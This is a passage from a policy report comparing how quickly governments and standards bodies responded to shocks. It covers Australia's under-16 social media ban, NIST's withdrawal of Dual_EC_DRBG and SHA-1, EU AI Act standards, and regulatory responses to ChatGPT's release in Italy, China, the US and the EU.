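The criticism of haste is weaker here than in 2019 in one respect, because the Act gave platforms a year before they had to comply. eSafety used the year to consult more than 345 people from over 160 organisations and to publish guidance, and the government paid for a trial of age-checking technology. But nobody could use that year to reconsider the basic decision, and Parliament had left the platforms' central duty vague, requiring them to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts.

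How quick Australia was also depends on the start date. The 80 days cover only the final stage, after ministers had decided. Counting from the *Wall Street Journal* report of September 2021, Australia took 38 months to pass its law and Britain took 25. Platforms' duties to protect children under the two laws took effect within five months of each other in 2025.

### The first year of enforcement

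By mid-December 2025 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March 2026 they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. Many of them had several accounts, some unused, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left.

Surveys give a better idea of the ban's effect. When eSafety surveyed 898 parents in January and February 2026, 49.7 percent said their child had an account on at least one platform before the ban, and 31.3 percent said their child had one after it. About 7 in 10 children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had their account. The most common reason, given by parents in two thirds of families where a child had kept an account, was that the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. eSafety also found that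 some platforms let children repeat the same age test until it put them at 16 or over.

A larger study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, found a smaller change. eSafety reports that the proportion of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent in the first three months. Use of the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Fewer children felt they were missing out, but some parents knew less about what their children did online, especially parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. The regulator considers it too early to judge whether the ban has achieved its aims and will publish further results until 2028, which gives other countries a definite date to wait for.

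Ten months after the duty began, no platform had faced a court case. eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and had hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-2026. To win penalties, it must prove that a platform did not take reasonable steps, which means showing what else the company could have done, how well that would have worked and what it would have cost. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it is complying and has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts.

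The government responded by planning further legislation, which would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and give the regulator stronger powers to demand information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). The bill reached the House on 29 June 2026 and passed there two days later (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*, 2026). A Senate committee backed it in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By 20 October, the communications minister was saying that the Commissioner had the new powers and was using them to prepare a case against the five services (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

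The vague wording that let the law pass in eight days may be partly why enforcement is slow. A detailed law would have taken longer to write, but the regulator would have had less to prove. The High Court could also still strike down the law. On 3 November 2026 it began hearing challenges from the rights group Digital Freedom Project and the discussion site Reddit. Both challenges are based partly on freedom of political communication, according to ABC News in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

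### The United States

Congress has argued about much the same harm since 2021 without passing a general law on it. Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

Both chambers tried again in 2026. The House passed a package on 29 June, but a competing Senate bill made its future uncertain (*Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, Roll Call, 2026). The vote was 267 to 117, and the package left out the duty of care that senators regard as essential (*US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, Stanciuc, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent its own version to the full Senate on 5 August, but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences (*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, Hagen, 2026).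 Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The Senate wants platforms to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). This requirement is holding up agreement, and it is closely tied to the argument over causes because courts would have to decide, case by case, whether a design feature had hurt a child and whether the company should have prevented it. Civil liberties groups have a separate fear, that the legislation would harm free speech and privacy, especially where a bill requires or encourages platforms to check ages, according to *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (Common Dreams, 2026).

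Congress moved faster on intimate images published without consent, a narrower harm whose cause nobody disputes. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, 11 months after senators introduced it. The act requires platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

### The four dates

The intervals for the two Christchurch cases start at the attack, and those for Britain start at Molly Russell's death. Harm to children in Australia and the United States has no comparable single event, so those rows start at the *Wall Street Journal* report. Britain's table entry leaves out the November 2020 rules on video-sharing services, which came from an EU directive and did not cover Instagram.

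| Case | The event | First binding act | Permanent rule | Rule in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch: Australia | 15 March 2019 | 5 April 2019, Act receives royal assent: 21 days | 5 April 2019, the same Act: 21 days | 6 April 2019: 22 days |
| Christchurch: EU | 15 March 2019 | 29 April 2021, regulation adopted: 25 months | 29 April 2021, the same regulation: 25 months | 7 June 2022: 38 months |
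| Harm to children: UK | 21 November 2017 | 26 October 2023, Act orders Ofcom to write codes: 71 months (first safety duties on platforms, 17 March 2025: 87 months) | 26 October 2023, the same Act: 71 months | 25 July 2025, child-protection duties: 92 months |
| Harm to children: Australia | 14 September 2021 | 10 December 2024, Act receives royal assent: 38 months (91 days from the government's promise) | 10 December 2024, the same Act: 38 months | 10 December 2025: 50 months (15 months from the promise) |
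| Harm to children: US federal law | 14 September 2021 | Open: bill awaiting a full Senate vote on 5 August 2026: more than 58 months | Open: more than 58 months | Open: more than 58 months |

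## Standards bodies: withdrawing broken cryptography and writing AI standards

Legislators often leave technical detail to others, as Australia's Parliament did when it required platforms to take "reasonable steps". Much of that detail ends up in technical standards, which are published documents that specify how a product or process should work, in enough detail that companies can make compatible products without consulting each other. A browser can open an encrypted connection to a bank's website because the programmers on both sides followed the same standards.

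### How committees write standards, and who has to follow them

Most standards go through similar stages. A committee agrees that a standard is needed, and experts write a draft. The public comments on the draft, the experts revise it, and the committee or its parent body approves it. Laboratories can then test products against the final text.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is the leading author of cryptography standards. Its legal responsibility covers only federal agencies outside national security, but *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes it as the de facto international source. It works slowly. By its own account (NIST, 2013), it decided in 1998 that its methods for generating random numbers would not meet future needs. With no emergency to respond to, it took eight years, until 2006, to publish new ones,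 even though it met little opposition.

Private companies can ignore NIST unless they sell to the US government. Those that do must send the part of a product that does the encryption, known as a cryptographic module, to an accredited laboratory, and NIST validates the result. Federal agencies may not buy modules that NIST has moved to its historical list, according to NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*. NIST can therefore close the federal market to an algorithm by withdrawing its approval, without a new statute.

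The same arrangement can spread a bad algorithm. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Scientific American that Microsoft, Cisco and other large companies included the generator described next mainly to qualify for government contracts.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers cannot easily produce large amounts of true randomness, so they use a formula to stretch a short random seed into many random-looking bits, from which programs make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the bits can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four such formulas in NIST's 2006 publication. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding points together. From a secret internal number *s*, it computes *s* × *Q* to produce its output and *s* × *P* to produce its next internal number. NIST supplied default values for *P* and *Q* without explaining where they came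 from. If whoever chose them knew a number *e* such that *P* = *e* × *Q*, that person could multiply the output point by *e* to get *s* × *P*, and so predict all later output. The formula drops 16 bits of each output, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities in moments. Without *e*, nobody could make these predictions in a practical amount of time.

Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site by researchers who studied the algorithm, reports that cryptographers raised concerns while the standard was still a draft. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described how a back door in the algorithm could work. NIST already knew of the concern and had responded by letting users generate their own points. This helped few users, because products that needed federal certification had to use the default points.

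On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had been weakening encryption standards. In a bulletin dated 9 September, four days later, NIST advised users to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG (Lennon 2013, *NIST Opens Draft Special Publication 800-90A*). NIST also reopened the standard for public comment until 6 November.

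Removing the algorithm took much longer. On 21 April 2014, day 228, NIST (2014) published a draft without it and asked for comments again. The final version, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), appeared on 24 June 2015. That November, *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) listed the algorithm as "disallowed" for federal use.

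Hardly anyone was defending the algorithm by then, so the 21 months from the press reports to the removal seem long. NIST was revising the whole document at the same time. The delay probably did little harm to anyone who had followed the September advice. Three approved generators remained, and most certified modules with Dual_EC_DRBG also contained another one, so some companies only had to change a setting. NIST's testing programme had also stopped accepting the algorithm in 2014, according to *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015).

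NIST's four-day response looks less impressive when measured from the Microsoft warning in 2007, six years before the newspaper reports. The mathematics did not change in that time. NIST already had information about the weakness, so this was not a detection lag in the usual sense. It lacked evidence that somebody had meant to exploit the weakness, and public pressure to act on it.

### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function. It turns a file of any size into a short string of 160 bits, called a hash. People use hashes to sign documents electronically because signing the hash is quicker than signing the whole file. The method is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. NIST's *SP 800-131A* (2011) gives the example of an attacker who has made two contracts with the same hash. The attacker can get someone to sign the harmless one, then claim that they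 signed the other.

Finding a collision in SHA-1, a 160-bit hash, by trial and error takes about 2<sup>80</sup> operations. On 15 February 2005, Schneier (2005) reported in *SHA-1 Broken* that three researchers had found a method that needed 2<sup>69</sup>, about 2,000 times fewer. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) published it later that year as the first attack on the full algorithm. Bellovin (2005) pointed out in *SHA-1 cracked* that NIST had said only a week earlier that there were no successful attacks. He also thought that 2<sup>69</sup> operations were probably still too many for the attack to be a practical threat.

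NIST had time to plan the withdrawal of SHA-1, and it used much of that time. Its policy of 15 March 2006, reprinted by NIST (2022), required federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010. In January 2011 NIST extended the deadline by three years. During that time SHA-1 was "deprecated", meaning agencies could use it but had to accept some risk. NIST justified the extension mainly by discussing signing keys. Mathematicians had been slower to break short keys than NIST had predicted, and some widely used protocols still needed them. NIST gave SHA-1 the same three years, although it expected attackers to produce collisions in the foreseeable future.

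On 23 February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues released the first public SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with different contents and the same hash (*Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, 2017). The attack took about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor followed by 110 years on a single graphics chip, but it was still more than 100,000 times faster than trial and error.

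The federal ban on new SHA-1 signatures began 37 months before the first proven collision, so by that measure NIST acted three years early. Measured from the 2005 attack, the ban took almost nine years. The 2005 date seems fairer, because that is when NIST learned it had a problem. But the 2005 attack was a forecast of harm, so the long delay did much less damage than it would have after an attack like the one on Colonial.

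Collisions don't threaten every use of a hash, and NIST let agencies keep SHA-1 for several other purposes. In December 2022, after attacks on those uses had become more severe, NIST announced that it would retire the algorithm completely by 31 December 2030. After that date, federal agencies will not be able to buy modules that still use SHA-1. In March 2023 NIST decided to remove SHA-1 from the formal standard, but it had not begun drafting the revision, according to its *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023).

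### How long replacement takes

An algorithm can stay in wide use after a standards body bans it. In February 2014, the month after NIST's ban on SHA-1 took effect, more than 98 percent of the web's security certificates still used the algorithm, according to Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014). Browsers use these signed files to check that a website is genuine. NIST's own website was using a SHA-1 certificate issued on 23 January, three weeks into the ban. NIST replaced it on 5 February, after Netcraft wrote about it.

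Site owners had little reason to hurry unless they expected an attack, and switching early might lose them visitors, because some old computers, including those running early versions of Windows XP, could not check the newer signatures. Browser makers ended the delay by setting dates after which their software would reject SHA-1 certificates. Microsoft had announced a cutoff at the end of 2016, and Google's Chrome stopped accepting the certificates in January 2017. For public websites, replacement took about three years from the start of the ban and 12 years from the attack. The few companies that controlled the browsers seem to have had more effect on the web than the federal rule did.

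Less visible uses of SHA-1 lasted longer. In the Mozilla bug tracker discussion *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a developer wrote in 2025 or later that Firefox still had to permit SHA-1 in one place because Mozilla had been signing browser extensions with it.

Dual_EC_DRBG also remained in use after NIST advised against it, with worse results. In December 2015, 27 months after NIST's bulletin, the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had planted unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG and that an intruder had replaced the point *Q*, which would let whoever chose the new point decrypt traffic. The next month, Juniper promised to remove the generator. The intruder had made the change in 2012, before the bulletin, and even customers who heard about the bulletin could not easily tell that it applied to their firewalls.

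### Post-quantum cryptography, begun before the shock

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that protect most internet connections. NIST formally invited proposals for replacements on 20 December 2016 and published the first three standards on 13 August 2024, almost 92 months later. No publicly known quantum computer could break either method by then, so the standards came before the shock and the latency was negative.

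The long competition also gave researchers time to find flaws. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that an attacker could recover one of its keys in a weekend on a laptop. If NIST had issued a standard in two or three years, it might have included Rainbow.

Replacing the old public-key methods may take longer than the competition did. In late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network company, already used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. Browser makers and a few big networks could make that change by updating their own software. Signatures were much further behind, because they depend on certificates, chips and equipment that many organisations control. As of late 2026, the migration is far from complete. In November 2024 NIST proposed disallowing the old methods after 2035, which would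 be more than 11 years after the first standards. When it announced its guidance on changing algorithms, NIST acknowledged that the migration had revealed "significant challenges" in adapting existing applications.

Starting early matters more for encryption than for signatures. Barker and Roginsky warn that an adversary may already have recorded encrypted messages sent over the internet, and can read them once the encryption is broken. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If information must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, a code-breaking machine that arrives in less than *x* + *y* years will expose some secrets. For example, if information must stay secret for 10 years and replacement takes 11, a machine that arrives in 20 years will expose some of it.

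### Standards for the EU AI Act

Unlike NIST, which wrote its post-quantum standards before anyone needed them, EU legislators set a compliance deadline for AI companies before the relevant standards had been written. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It requires these systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves the technical detail to standards.

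CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, are responsible for this work. After they publish a standard, the European Commission reviews it and can list it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose models in the meantime.

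The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, 23 months later. The target slipped to August 2025 and then to 2026, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed drafts that passed the public enquiry vote to skip the final vote. On that schedule the work would take 40 to 43 months instead of 23. The first drafts have gone out for public comment, according to the AI Standards Hub, but companies cannot rely on a standard until the Commission has listed it.

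The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie both dates to the availability of standards and other guidance, with a latest date for each. Liu records that the amended Act delays the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

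The EU could have applied the duties on time without standards, leaving each company to show in its own way that its system complied. Companies argued that this would be expensive and uncertain, and the Commission had also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The delay roughly restores the preparation time in the original plan, which gave companies 15 months between the deadline for standards and the first duties. If the standards arrive in the last quarter of 2026, companies will have 11 to 14 months, minus the time the Commission takes to review them.

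Tying a legal duty to an unfinished standard still creates an incentive to delay, because people from companies that the law will bind sit on the committees writing the standard. The exchanges and brokers that built and paid for the US audit trail were in a similar position. There is no good evidence that anyone slowed the AI standards on purpose. The subject is hard enough to explain a long delay, since engineers have agreed ways to measure whether a cable is safe but not whether a hiring system is fair.

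### The four dates

The intervals for Dual_EC_DRBG start at the press reports, and those for SHA-1 start at the first public report of the attack. Counting from the Microsoft warning of August 2007, the removal of Dual_EC_DRBG would have taken about 94 months.

| Date | Dual_EC_DRBG | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 5 September 2013 | 15 February 2005 |
| First binding act | 24 June 2015, NIST removes it from the standard: 21 months (advice against use, 9 September 2013: 4 days) | 15 March 2006, NIST requires agencies to stop using it for new signatures after 2010: 13 months |
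| Permanent rule | 24 June 2015, the same revision: 21 months | January 2011, NIST publishes the ban with a later deadline: about 71 months |
| Rule in operation | 24 June 2015: 21 months (explicitly disallowed for federal use, November 2015: 26 months) | 1 January 2014, ban on new signatures: 106 months (all uses, planned for 31 December 2030: 310 months) |

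## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

On 30 November 2022 the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answered typed questions in fluent prose, as a "research preview". Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Unlike a market crash or a ransomware attack, the launch did no visible damage, so governments first had to decide what the problem was.

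Italy, China, the United States and the European Union all responded to ChatGPT's release, so their speeds can be compared without worrying that one faced a worse shock than another. The comparison is still imperfect. Italy's regulator was concerned with privacy, China's with control of information, the United States largely with national security, and the EU with product safety and fundamental rights. Italy also belongs to the EU and used an EU law, and OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, where the regulator was responding to Chinese chatbots. Day numbers below count from 30 November 2022.

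### Italy: an order in 120 days

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, and an authority in each member state enforces it. Italy's is the Garante. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante opened an inquiry after seeing press reports, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March, ten days after the fault, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

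The Garante's president issued the order alone, as the regulator's internal rules allow in an emergency, and the board ratified it on 8 April. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The order did not ban the chatbot itself, but OpenAI could hardly run the service without handling users' data, so the company blocked access from Italy.

The fault occurred 110 days into the 120, but the Garante's main objections had little to do with it. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people and did not check users' ages. All of this was already the case on launch day, and anyone who opened an account could have noticed the missing age check. Most of the 120 days were therefore probably detection lag.

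The Garante was much quicker the next time. In January 2025 it took similar action against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, ten days after the company released its R1 model. That ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed to get back into Italy

OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set out nine requirements and agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The last two had later deadlines. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and restored the service that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). Italian users had been without it for about four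 weeks.

By then OpenAI had published a notice about its use of personal data in training and linked to it on the sign-up page. People in Europe could use a form to object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion, and users could keep their chats out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

In 29 days, OpenAI made real changes to a product with a huge number of users, but mostly to its web pages and forms. A child could get past the age check by typing a false date of birth. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, or have their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI answered that it was still researching correction.

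OpenAI had more trouble with the two remaining requirements. It had to start checking users' ages properly by 30 September, and on 29 September it told the Garante that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to do so. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media, after agreeing the content with the Garante. OpenAI placed newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer without that agreement, and the Garante objected strongly.

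Blocking the service disrupted its users' work, though apparently only briefly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass online blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people evading the ban.

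### The fine, and its annulment

The Garante's investigation continued after the service returned. On 2 November 2024, day 703, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The decision became public that December, when ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate".

On 18 March 2026, 1,204 days after ChatGPT's release, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the Garante's whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally opened the case that led to the fine.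 The court held that the Garante should then have passed the file to Ireland, because it had not yet made a final decision.

The judgment did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because some of the conduct ended before OpenAI had any base in Ireland. If that is right, a company could prevent every EU regulator from acting on its conduct during a launch by opening an EU office before any of them finished its case. As of March 2026, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

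No other European authority has reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period to compare with Italy's. The Cross-Border Data Forum lists investigations by Spain, Poland, France and several German states, but had found no final decision by any of them. These authorities were applying the same law to much the same facts as the Garante, so Italy's 120 days show how quickly a regulator could act under the GDPR, but are a poor guide to how quickly European privacy regulators usually act. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent. That was about three and a half years after the launch.

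### China: rules built on earlier rules

China had already adopted a rule on AI-generated text when ChatGPT launched. The rule covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for using AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the Chinese internet, adopted it on 3 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after the launch (*Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services*, 2022). *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) dates the final version to 25 November, five days before the launch.

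The deep-synthesis rule had in turn borrowed from a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts or news stories a user sees. That regulation took effect in March 2022 and created a government registry. Developers whose algorithms could influence public opinion had to assess the algorithms' security and file details of how they trained and used them. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because officials could reuse it in each later rule instead of inventing a new procedure.

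Measured strictly, China's first binding rule on this kind of product has a latency of minus five days, because it came five days before ChatGPT's release. The regulator did not think the rule was enough, since it had been written mainly to address deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings of real people). On 11 April 2023, day 132, the regulator published a draft written for chatbots. It issued the final measures jointly with six other bodies on 10 July, day 222, and they took effect on 15 August, day 258.

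The regulator took 90 days to go from draft to final text for chatbots, compared with 126 for recommendation algorithms and 301 for deep synthesis. But the ideas behind the rules were older than any of these drafts. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows them back to 2017, when the Communist Party became alarmed by news apps that let algorithms pick the stories. A country starting with no registry or earlier rules could not expect to match the 258 days.

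The 90 days of consultation also changed the text a good deal. The draft had held companies responsible for the legitimacy of their training data, required users to register under their real names, and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the final version dropped all three. It required companies to take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their data and exempted systems that did not serve the public. Officials called the rules "interim", but they have no expiry date, so they count here as permanent.

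Chinese companies changed their behaviour before the measures took effect. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but initially limited it to invited users. After receiving official approval, it opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the measures came into force. Companies had also been filing under the older rule, and in June the regulator listed 41 registered deep-synthesis products, including a Baidu language model, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023).

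The Chinese rules also changed what chatbots say, which the Italian order barely did. Providers must keep output in line with "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots routinely refuse to discuss subjects like the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The response was effective by the government's own aims. It shows how much a regulator can shape a product when companies need its approval to launch, though people outside China may not want the same result.

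### The United States: an order that lasted 448 days

The White House began by getting promises from seven companies, including OpenAI. On 21 July 2023, day 233, they agreed to test their models for dangers before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nobody could enforce these promises, so they don't count as a binding act.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's release. An executive order directs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where a statute allows. To reach AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, very large models. The companies had to report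 on their training, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report them too.

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024, and the White House announced the next day that it had used the power. The United States therefore took 334 days after ChatGPT's release to bind its own agencies and about 424 days to bind any AI company.

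The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, was trained with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by outside estimates, a fifth of the threshold. The duty was aimed at the next generation of models, and OpenAI did not have to change anything in ChatGPT to comply. Its effect on companies is hard to judge because the reports were confidential. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never adopted the rule.

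A more visible result was the AI Safety Institute, which the department set up within NIST, the standards agency, soon after Biden signed the order. In late 2024 the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily, not because of the reporting duty.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted 448 days. The institute stayed open, and the government later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

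### The European Union: one law, several latencies

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. A model like the one behind ChatGPT was awkward to classify because it can write a poem, grade an essay or rank applicants.

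The EU had noticed this gap before the launch. Member states had already drafted a negotiating position that extended some duties to general-purpose AI but left most of the detail for later. They agreed on it on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch. ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for fuller rules on the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, and the talks nearly failed. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023.

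When the EU "responded" to ChatGPT depends on which step ends the count.

| Where the count ends | Date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement on the text | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| Formal adoption (signature) | 13 June 2024 | 561 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| General-purpose obligations apply to new models | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| Commission can enforce them with fines | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |
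| Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | 1,706 |

Every row is correct, though the last figure is more than four times the first. The agreement date is useful for judging how long politicians took to decide, and the agreement gave companies early notice of the coming rules. But the time to agreement is not comparable to Italy's 120 days, because no one had to comply with anything on 8 December 2023. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the dates that matter are 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026.

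A comparison between countries can also depend on which row is used. The EU reached political agreement only 39 days after the US executive order. But if both counts end when a developer first had a duty, the EU took 976 days and the United States about 424.

The table follows the Act's original timetable for general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems have a separate timetable, and the EU postponed them because the standards were late. According to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026), a 2026 political deal to amend the Act mostly affects industrial systems and products that already had their own safety laws.

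Since August 2025 every company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act has exemptions for some open models. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

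A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began and more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. The public can now read summaries of training data that companies used to keep to themselves. The effect on safety testing is harder to see, because several signatories had published their own safety policies before the duties began. The Commission also could not fine anyone for the first year.

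The EU also had the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and puts extra duties on the largest. The act entered into force two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, but ChatGPT became subject to those extra duties only in August 2026, 45 months after the launch (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). This was one of the slowest of these responses, although the fastest, Italy's, also relied on an existing law.

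### How to count a response that did not last

The US executive order is hard to record in a table of response times because it came 334 days after ChatGPT's release but is no longer in force. Listing only the 334 days would suggest that the order still stands, while omitting it or treating the case as still open would hide the fact that a US government acted in 11 months. The 334 days are enough to show how fast a government can act, but judging whether people are protected also requires the date the order ended.

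Both dates together give the share of the time since the shock during which a duty was in force. There were 1,466 days between ChatGPT's launch and 5 December 2026. The American reporting duty covered at most 358 of them, or 24 percent. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models started 18 months later than the American duty but have covered 490 days, or 33 percent. China's measures for chatbots have covered 1,208 days, or 82 percent. So although the United States acted before the EU, its duty covered a smaller share of the period. These shares don't measure how strict each duty was or whether anyone enforced it.

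Italy's fine raises a slightly different problem from Biden's order, which had legal force until his successor revoked it, because a court annulled the fine. OpenAI never paid the €15 million, since the court suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a financial guarantee and later cancelled the guarantee. It makes sense to record the fine with both dates, but not to count it as a penalty that OpenAI paid. The annulment doesn't affect the emergency order of March 2023 or the changes OpenAI made because of it.

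### The four dates

All intervals start on 30 November 2022. The American row ends on the day the order underlying the proposed reporting rule was revoked.

| Case | First binding act | Permanent rule | Rule in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 March 2023, Garante's emergency order: 120 days | No new rule: the GDPR already covered the problem | Since May 2018, before the event |
| China | 10 July 2023, measures for generative AI: 222 days (deep-synthesis rule, 25 November 2022: minus 5 days) | 10 July 2023, the same measures: 222 days | 15 August 2023: 258 days |
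| United States | 30 October 2023, executive order: 334 days (duty on companies, by 28 January 2024: about 424 days) | Open: reporting rule proposed in September 2024, not adopted by 20 January 2025: more than 782 days | Open: more than 782 days |
| European Union | 13 June 2024, AI Act: 561 days (duties on model developers, 2 August 2025: 976 days) | 13 June 2024, the same Act: 561 days | 2 August 2025: 976 days (with fines, 2 August 2026: 1,341 days) |

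## Government responses to powerful AI systems in 2026

The US government took about 424 days after ChatGPT's release to place a duty on any AI company. In June 2026, it made Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude chatbot, withdraw two new models three days after their release.

### The order on voluntary testing

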